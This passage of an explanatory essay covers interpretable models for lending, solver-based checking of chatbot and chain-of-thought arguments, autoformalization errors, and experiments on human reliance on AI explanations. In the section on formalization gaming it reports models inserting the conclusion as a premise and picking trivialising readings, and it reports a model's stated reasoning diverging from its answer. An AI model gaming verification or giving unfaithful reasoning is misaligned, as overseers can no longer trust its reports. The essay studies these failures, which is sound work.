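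A small gap in accuracy may be due to chance. Suppose two models make different yes/no decisions on 100 of 1,000 test cases. If one is a percentage point more accurate, it is right on 55 of those 100 cases and the other on 45, a split that could easily come from 100 coin tosses. With a gap like that, the lender should choose the model that is easier to explain. But a real gap of one point means 1,000 more mistakes for every 100,000 applicants, and those mistakes also harm people.

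A shallow tree or a short rule list is the best choice if it comes close to the yardstick and the lender must explain every decision. Its explanations cover all inputs and take almost no time to compute, and staff can read the whole model. If the tree falls clearly behind because the outcome depends on many small effects, an additive model is the next to try, preferably one with step functions and no interactions.

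If neither comes close, boosted trees or a random forest can still be a reasonable choice for a lender. The developer should limit the number and depth of the trees before training, so that a solver can handle the model, and check how long the explanations are on real cases before deploying it.

A neural network makes sense mainly for images, sound and text, where simpler models are far less accurate. Its users can expect explanations only for small networks, and those explanations hold only within a set distance of the input. There is currently no prospect of a proved explanation for a tabular foundation model. A lender that must give reasons could still compare its explainable model with one to measure how much accuracy it is giving up.

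## Checking the arguments that language models give

Banks and airlines increasingly use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer customers' questions. Solvers cannot explain these answers the way they explain a classifier's decisions. Language models are far larger than the networks solvers can handle, and they use curved functions such as softmax in every layer, where an encoding cannot leave them out.

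A much faster solver would help little, because single words make poor features. Suppose a customer writes, "My flight was cancelled. Can I have a refund?" An abductive explanation would fix some of these words and guarantee that the model would give the same answer whatever words replaced the others. Most replacements would produce gibberish, and a few, such as "wasn't" for "was", would reverse the meaning, so the explanation would probably have to fix nearly every word. The meaning of "the same decision" is also unclear, since a model can word one answer in many ways.

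Researchers therefore translate the model's argument into logical formulas and use a solver to test whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises. The translation is called autoformalization, and language models usually do it too. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a 2026 survey, notes that the field still has no unified formulation of the task for first-order logic, which can express statements about all the members of a group.

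### An answer that leaves out a condition

Suppose an airline's refund policy has three rules:

1. A passenger gets a refund if the airline cancelled the flight, the passenger claims within 90 days, and the passenger did not accept another flight.
2. A passenger who accepted another flight gets no refund.
3. A passenger who claims after 90 days gets no refund.

Let $c$ stand for a cancelled flight, $w$ for a claim within 90 days, $b$ for accepting another flight and $r$ for a refund. The rules become

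$$c \wedge w \wedge \neg b \rightarrow r \qquad\quad b \rightarrow \neg r \qquad\quad \neg w \rightarrow \neg r$$

The chatbot tells a customer, "You will get a refund, because we cancelled your flight and you claimed within 90 days." The premises of this argument are $c$ and $w$, and the conclusion is $r$. To test it, the solver looks for a case that satisfies the three rules together with $c$, $w$ and $\neg r$. It finds one in which the passenger claimed in time after a cancellation but had accepted another flight ($b$), so the conclusion does not follow from the premises. The premises don't rule out a refund either, because the solver also finds a case with a refund, in which $b$ is false.

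The counterexample shows what is missing from the chatbot's answer. If the answer also states that the customer did not accept another flight, the first rule forces $r$ to be true, so no counterexample exists and the argument is valid. The query is the same as for a classifier, except that the constraints describe the airline's policy instead of the model.

A mistake in the translation can make the result wrong. If the first rule loses its last condition and becomes $c \wedge w \rightarrow r$, the chatbot's original answer will pass the solver's check. The faulty rule also conflicts with the second one. If a customer accepted another flight after a cancellation and claimed in time, the rules now require both a refund and no refund, so they imply that no such customer can exist.

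### Checking reasoning step by step

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks this reasoning one step at a time. A language model translates each step into a formula, and an SMT solver tests whether the step follows from the earlier ones. If the step neither follows from them nor contradicts them, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, a source document or common sense.

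In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, lives with a parent, and wants to know about a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18" needs the extra premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Under the source document's rule, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, so Charlie does too. The paper adds that the system would report a contradiction if the step had been "at most 15", but this is wrong because a 14-year-old satisfies both age limits. With the premise as written, the solver could establish only that the step does not follow.

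The table shows results for reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| Questions | Arguments that passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check is good evidence that an answer is correct in the logic puzzles, but in biomedicine it raises the likelihood of a correct answer by only three percentage points. Without the search for missing premises, at most 3.3% of arguments passed on any dataset, so nearly all of them had left something unstated.

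Supplying premises is also risky. In the refund example, a system could add the premise that passengers never accept another flight after a cancellation, and then approve the faulty answer. VeriCoT lists its premises so that people can reject them, and a second language model can also judge them. That model accepted 83.9% of the common-sense premises in the tax questions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the system cannot guarantee that the premises or the original text are correct.

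An earlier system, Explanation-Refiner, described by Quan and colleagues in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024), repairs written explanations as well as checking them. A theorem prover tries to derive a sentence from a premise and a written explanation. If it fails, a language model uses the prover's feedback to rewrite the explanation. With every model tested, more explanations were valid after rewriting. On the WorldTree dataset, where the method did less well, three smaller models repaired only 3% to 5% of the explanations. Many first attempts failed because the formulas translated from the text contained syntax errors, which kept the prover from assessing the logic. The method in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) reduced such errors by analysing each sentence's grammar before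 translating it, and needed 31% to 59% fewer calls to the language model, depending on the dataset.

### Amazon's commercial service

Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that run chatbots. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Most of them work for Amazon, and the figures below are theirs.

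The service first translates a company's policy document into rules, which the company's staff can inspect and correct. Three language models then separately translate each chatbot answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations, and by default the service returns a verdict only if all three agree. The verdict can be "valid", "invalid" if the rules contradict the conclusion, "satisfiable" if the conclusion could be true or false, or "impossible" if the premises conflict with the rules. The chatbot's first answer about the refund would be "satisfiable".

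One example involves a park with a complicated price list. A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly replies that this is not enough. The solver found that paying with 15 credits brings the total to $35.34. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents each and spend each one as a dollar, which saves money here even though using credits reduces the senior discount. The chatbot's answer looks right because the ordinary price for seniors is $35.75 with tax, and two Claude models from 2025 accepted it.

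AWS's 2025 launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". An and colleagues got less impressive results when they tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, running each answer three times without correcting the translated rules by hand. They also tested language models that judged the answers directly.

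| Method | Answers approved | Wrong approvals | Share of correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 179 | 10 (5.6%) | 14.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 344 | 27 (7.8%) | 28.0% |
| Three language model judges agree | 396 | 30 (7.6%) | 32.4% |

The paper reports "soundness" of 99.4% for the first row because it counts the ten wrong approvals as a share of all 1,689 decisions. By that measure, a service that never approved anything would score 100%. The 5.6% is more relevant to a customer who has received an approved answer, and the difference between that and the judges' 7.6% could be due to chance. An and colleagues defend the low approval rate by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm in a regulated industry than a referral to a human agent. The solver's counterexamples also help a chatbot correct itself. On policies from six businesses, three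 rounds of revision raised the share of answers the service approved from 9% to 46%.

Correcting the rules by hand helped in a test on the airline Ryanair's refund policy. The document first states that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation missed the connection between the two, as in the faulty refund rule above. When a question concerned such a passenger, the service returned "impossible" along with the two conflicting rules. After several hours of corrections, wrong approvals fell from two out of 13 approvals to none out of 20, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The test is small, and a service wrong in 10% of its approvals would still have a 12% chance of getting 20 right in a row.

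### How often translations go wrong

A developer can check a classifier's encoding by running both on the same inputs. There is no equally direct test for the translation of a sentence into logic, because a sentence cannot be run. Getting the expected result from the solver does not show that the translation is correct, because a wrong formula often gives the same result.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, collected 950 translations by language models that all gave the expected verdict. In 260 of them, the formulas were not equivalent to the reference translation, but this share reflects how the researchers built the benchmark and is not a general error rate. They compared ways of telling good translations from bad ones, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The solver's verdict alone scores 0.5 by design. Voting among five translations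 scored 0.863, and a language model that they trained for the task scored 0.961. On six other collections of logic problems, the trained model scored between 0.642 and 0.964. Because it is also a neural network, it can't prove that a translation is correct.

One way to check the formula is to translate it back into ordinary language. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) do this, then translate the result into logic again and use a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried it on two Texas legal codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The rules that failed had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as those that passed. But in Singh and colleagues' comparison, back-translation scored only 0.578. One likely reason is that a mistake in the first translation can go undetected. If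 that translation drops "did not accept another flight", an accurate back-translation will describe the shorter rule, and the second formula will match the first.

Comparing several independent translations can also show that the original text is ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses disagreement between translations to find ambiguity in requirements for medical-device software. An and colleagues could not tell whether Ryanair's refund for delays of at least five hours includes passengers who travelled anyway, so no translation of that rule is right until the airline decides.

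Agreement between translations is weaker evidence, because they can share a mistake. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) prints four translations of a question that compares Genghis Khan with Julius Caesar, apparently by how many people are related to each. One uses at least a million people for Genghis Khan and at most 500,000 for Caesar, while another has 16 and 1. All four include the statement that Genghis Khan's number is larger, which is what the question asks. A solver can confirm only that this answer does not contradict itself.

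Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, measured how often models assume what they are supposed to prove. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems to translate and prove in Lean, a proof assistant. When the models did both in one pass, they usually reported failure rather than forcing a proof, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. In another set-up, the models had to finalize the translation before proving the conclusion. GPT-5 then added premises in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of these the added premise was the conclusion itself.

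A program can catch this by comparing the two lists of premises. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were harder to detect because it mistranslated the premises at the start and then used the same mistranslations throughout. In one problem, it wrote that one reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", and used that reading.

A translator can also silently correct a false step in a chain of thought, which leads the solver to accept reasoning that was wrong. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for this by altering true mathematical statements to make them false and checking whether their translations are false too.

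### Proofs in mathematics

Mathematics avoids most of these problems. Lean checks every step of a proof, and a public library supplies most of the definitions. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem says what they intend. They don't have to check the translation of the proof, because if a step is mistranslated and Lean still accepts the proof, the result is a different proof of the same theorem.

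On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator (a kind of transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space, and Claude constructed an operator that does not.

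The history in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) shows why an author's record is a poor substitute for a checked proof. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space has a nontrivial invariant subspace, but they withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Per Enflo, who had helped settle the problem for Banach spaces, a more general class, in the 1980s, announced the same result in 2023. Few people had a better record on the problem, but a theorem by Claude shows that his claim is false.

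According to Anthropic, the Lean proof has no gaps and uses only the three standard axioms, and two external checkers accepted it. Anthropic also acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check of both the proof and the statement. The auditors rebuilt the proof, and three checkers accepted it. They then expanded every definition in the formal statement and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. When they deleted the word "closed", which makes the statement false, Lean rejected the altered version. Anyone who still doubts the wording can compare it with Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, a formal version of the question, which others wrote before the proof existed.

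A reader can therefore accept the theorem without knowing how often Claude is right about mathematics. Writing such proofs has also become much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that people expected the formal proof to take years. Claude turned the 129-page original into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. Nobody has to read those lines to trust the result, because the theorem itself fits in one sentence.

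Company policies use terms like "delayed" and "stable income" that no public library defines. They can also produce many rules. In one of An and colleagues' tests, a 274-page document became 1,467 rules, and a mistake in any of them could make a wrong answer pass the check.

### A valid argument and the actual cause

Checking an argument shows that the answer has support, but not why the model gave that answer. Why it did so makes no difference for a theorem, and a passenger who wants a refund mainly needs the answer to be right under the policy.

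A model's written reasoning may not contain the cause of its answer. In one of Kim and colleagues' problems, DeepSeek-R1 had to decide whether a statement about "a design by Max" was true, false or uncertain. It interpreted the phrase as a design that Max adores. Its reasoning concluded "uncertain", but it answered "true", and the correct answer was "false". The reasoning does not include whatever led the model from "uncertain" to "true". This single case shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often. Kim and colleagues also used a language model to look for unfaithful translations, and it missed the change in the phrase's meaning.

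Explanation-Refiner rewrites an explanation until the prover accepts it, and Amazon's service helps a chatbot do the same with its answers. The final text may be a better argument than the first, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached its original conclusion, because the model wrote it afterwards.

The difference between justifying a decision and identifying its cause matters most when someone suspects discrimination. Suppose a lender's language model refuses an applicant and gives the argument that the policy requires a stable income, which the applicant lacks. A solver confirms that the refusal follows from the policy. The applicant's postcode may still have influenced the decision, and the model might have approved someone from a wealthier area who also lacked a stable income. The checked argument supports only the claim that there were good reasons for the refusal, and only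 if the policy itself is sound.

To test for this, the lender can change the postcode and run the model again. If the decision changes, the postcode made a difference, even if the argument about income was valid. If the decision stays the same, the lender has learned about only one altered application and would have to sample more to learn about others.

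## Whether explanations lead people to rely on the right decisions

An explanation can be correct, short and fully checked without improving anyone's decisions. Suppose a loan officer sees a model's recommendation on each application and makes the final decision. The officer should accept the correct recommendations and reject the wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Many studies instead ask people how much they trust a model or how well they think they understand it, but trust and perceived understanding can both increase while decisions get worse.

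In this example, the model is right about 80 of 100 applications.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Recommendations accepted in total | 78 | 91 |
| Right decisions | 82 | 79 |

With explanations, the officer accepts more recommendations and would probably report more trust in the model. But the explanations also make the wrong recommendations more convincing, so the number of decisions the officer gets right falls from above 80, which is what the model gets right alone, to below it.

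Every decision a model makes, right or wrong, has an abductive explanation, so the existence of a proof does not help the officer decide which recommendations to reject. The officer has to judge that from the explanation's content, for example by noticing that a refusal depends only on a postcode.

### Experiments with sufficient rules

No published experiment seems to have shown people explanations that a solver had proved. The closest substitute is Anchors, whose rules look like abductive explanations but allow exceptions. At least five experiments have tested Anchors on people, but only one measured whether people made better decisions.

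*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports an experiment in which 288 people were each asked to approve or refuse eight loan applications. One group worked alone, and another saw a random forest's recommendation with its confidence and test accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: an Anchors rule, a chart of SHAP scores, three similar applicants, or three counterfactuals (altered versions of the applicant that would get the opposite decision). The model was wrong about three of the eight applications.

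No type of explanation raised accuracy significantly at the threshold Cau and Spano had set in advance (p < 0.01). Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by SHAP (p = 0.035). Cau and Spano report no such trend for Anchors. Twelve people called the Anchors rules useful and easy to understand, but another twelve found them hard to understand and lacking any reasoning.

A follow-up analysis separated correct recommendations from wrong ones. If its coefficients have their usual meaning, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the model was wrong, and made almost no difference when it was right. This result is exploratory and based on only three wrong recommendations. Help with rejecting wrong recommendations would be more valuable to a loan officer than the greater reliance on correct ones that Cau and Spano emphasise. People also found counterfactuals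 harder to understand than SHAP scores.

The other experiments tested how well people understood the model or its output. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) reported that people who saw the rules could predict a model's behaviour on new cases with less effort and fewer errors than people who saw linear explanations or none. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) found much less benefit. Their 32 students studied examples of a model's predictions and predicted its output on new cases, then predicted again after seeing explanations of the examples. On income data, the students' accuracy averaged 71% before the explanations. Anchors raised it by 5.0 percentage points and LIME by 11.3, but only the LIME gain was statistically significant. On film reviews, Anchors raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

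Both results may be right, because Hase and Bansal made students predict every case and the earlier study did not. A sufficient rule covers only the cases that match it, so a careful reader should decline to predict the others. Forcing a guess therefore puts such rules at a disadvantage and would do the same to abductive explanations.

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed each of 438 people one of six explanation displays for a loan model that favoured men. The table gives average scores for four of the displays. Ceteris-Paribus profiles chart how the model's output changes as one feature varies.

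| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP (waterfall plot) | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, because they were more likely to notice its bias. Trust rose when the researchers made the model fairer. A drop in trust can therefore be a sign that an explanation is working. Anchors scored low on comprehension partly because the questions asked which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision each way, and a sufficient rule does not contain that information. But the effect of Anchors on perceived bias should worry anyone who gives people abductive explanations, since a rule can leave out the applicant's sex whenever other facts are enough to explain the decision, even if the model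 uses sex elsewhere.

The fifth experiment, a small pilot in *Minimalistic Explanations* (2019), used photographs. When the model's label was right, people recognised the object more easily from the fragments that Anchors selected, so an unrecognisable fragment might alert them to a mistake. Proved explanations of images probably would not help in this way, because they often contain a lot of background that people cannot interpret even when the label is right.

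### Why people accept wrong advice

Far more experiments have tested other kinds of explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that when earlier studies found a benefit from explanations, the model was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have raised their score, whether or not they understood it.

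Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 people. The tasks were judging whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People were right 89% of the time when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations helped people when the model was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to see.

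This should apply to proved explanations too, since a reason can make a recommendation more persuasive whether or not the recommendation is right. Exact explanations might avoid one problem seen in a pilot, where people were confused when an explanation did not seem to fit the model's behaviour. The main experiment also tried phrases that a researcher had picked by hand, and these did not raise accuracy significantly either. But they were meant to be convincing and did not describe the model more faithfully, so the experiment does not show whether exact explanations would do better.

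Broader research on people working with AI shows similar results. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination outperformed the better of the two when people were better than the AI, but fell short of it when the AI was better. Most of those systems did not use generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.53 better than people alone.

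The 2026 analysis also links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. This is limited evidence that explanations help people rely on the right decisions, because the comparison leaves out how well the AI does alone. If the AI is more accurate than the people, explanations can produce such a gain just by making people agree with it. The link is also only a correlation across experiments that differ in other ways.

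An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why reliance on correct advice and reliance on wrong advice should be reported separately. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. Yet people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

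Some explanations do seem to help people rely on the right decisions. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people relied on the model more appropriately when they saw similar past cases than when they saw feature scores, partly because they became suspicious when the model had been wrong about those cases. A lender could add past cases to a proved rule. In the earlier example of a postcode where the model refused everyone, the officer would also see that 40 of the 100 past borrowers from that postcode had repaid. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

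### Length and structure

How long an explanation takes to read depends on its form, not on whether someone has proved it, so experiments with hand-written rules should apply directly to proved explanations. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed a practice test. Participants used sets of rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that outside knowledge could not help them.

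Lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added around 10 seconds to each answer. Introducing new concepts, such as a named combination of symptoms, added up to about 20 seconds, while repeating the same terms added only a few. People answered faster when the combination was written out within a longer line than when it was named and defined separately. A lender that defines a term such as "secured applicant" to shorten its letters might therefore make them slower to read.

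None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. However, the longest rule set had ten lines, and the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so this result is not evidence that people can follow an explanation of 36 sonar readings.

The kind of question mattered more. People typically took 10 to 20 seconds longer, and made more mistakes, when asked whether an answer would change if one fact changed than when asked to apply the rules. A refused applicant has to work out the same kind of change when deciding what to improve. Contrastive explanations can be derived from a full list of abductive ones, but a lender should not leave that to the applicant.

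Logicians may also overestimate how readable their notation is. *STL* (2023) reports an experiment in which people used temporal logic formulas, which describe how a system may behave over time, to judge whether the system would do what it should. The formulas were not easy to interpret, and experts in formal methods were overconfident in their readings.

### What readers may take "proved" to mean

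A customer who hears that an explanation has been proved may conclude that the loan refusal itself is right. A loan officer could make the same mistake and stop looking for errors.

This danger is plausible, but no experiment seems to have measured how often it occurs. A simple one would show two groups the same rules and recommendations, tell one group that the rules are proved and the other that they are estimates, and count how many wrong recommendations each group accepts. Asking readers whether they understand the guarantee would not be a good test, because in the study by Kaufman and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding were only loosely related to their actual scores.

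It may not be enough to warn people about the guarantee's scope, for example by writing, "This describes how our model decides. It does not show that you would fail to repay." In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) told all their participants that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, yet most of those who saw a misleading explanation still trusted the model. Because everyone received their warning, the experiment cannot show whether it helped a little.

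*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes adding a second explanation to correct the likely misreading of the first. If the first is a proof of a loan refusal, the second could give the share of similar past borrowers who repaid. Unlike a general warning, that share gives the reader a concrete reason to doubt the decision.

### When one explanation hides another

Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment mainly tested the effect of leaving information out of explanations. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's own rules or one of three approximations, all of which agreed with the model on more than 97% of test cases.

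| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| Approximation with race, gender and criminal history | 10% |
| Approximation with none of these | 70% |
| Approximation with criminal history but not race or gender | 88% |

The criminal history consisted of earlier jail time and failures to appear in court. Each group had only about ten students, but the differences were very large.

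Lakkaraju and Bastani show that if a harmless feature and a prohibited one always match in the data, an explanation can name the harmless feature while the model uses the prohibited one, and still agree with the model on every example in the data. An abductive explanation proved to hold for all inputs cannot make this substitution, because it must also hold where the two features differ. Adding a constraint that the features always match removes this protection.

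When a decision has several correct explanations, a lender can choose one that leaves out the postcode and still send a valid certificate proving it correct. Sending all the explanations is often impractical because there can be very many, as *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) notes.

Letting people ask questions may work better. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other participants explore different explanations of the bail model, only one trusted it, though six people are too few to establish much. A logical explainer could offer something similar by letting the applicant name a feature, such as postcode or age, and testing whether it is relevant to the decision.

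### Contrasts and plainer wording

Contrastive explanations have some support from experiments, though the term often means something looser than the logical definition. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that explanations comparing the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made can improve people's own decision-making skills. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies software agents that act on beliefs and goals, found contrastive explanations significantly shorter than full ones. It also cites an earlier experiment with self-driving cars, in which contrastive explanations did not improve understanding but made people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

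Giving reasons for both answers does not reliably improve people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues tried this whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with those recommendations less often, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

A language model can also put the explanation into words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text from a language model to explanation charts raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust. Those ratings do not show whether people made better decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible long explanations without checking them closely. It proposes offering supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low.

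In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. These correlations don't establish cause, but they are a reason to show the officer the applicant's record next to any explanation.

Rewording an explanation can also undermine its guarantee. A language model might turn "we refuse everyone who has a poor credit history and no collateral" into "we refused you mainly because of your credit history". The second version sounds friendlier, but it omits the collateral and no longer states a rule that anyone can check. For a short explanation, a fixed template with the features filled in by a program avoids this risk, and the lender can test the wording on readers before sending it to applicants.
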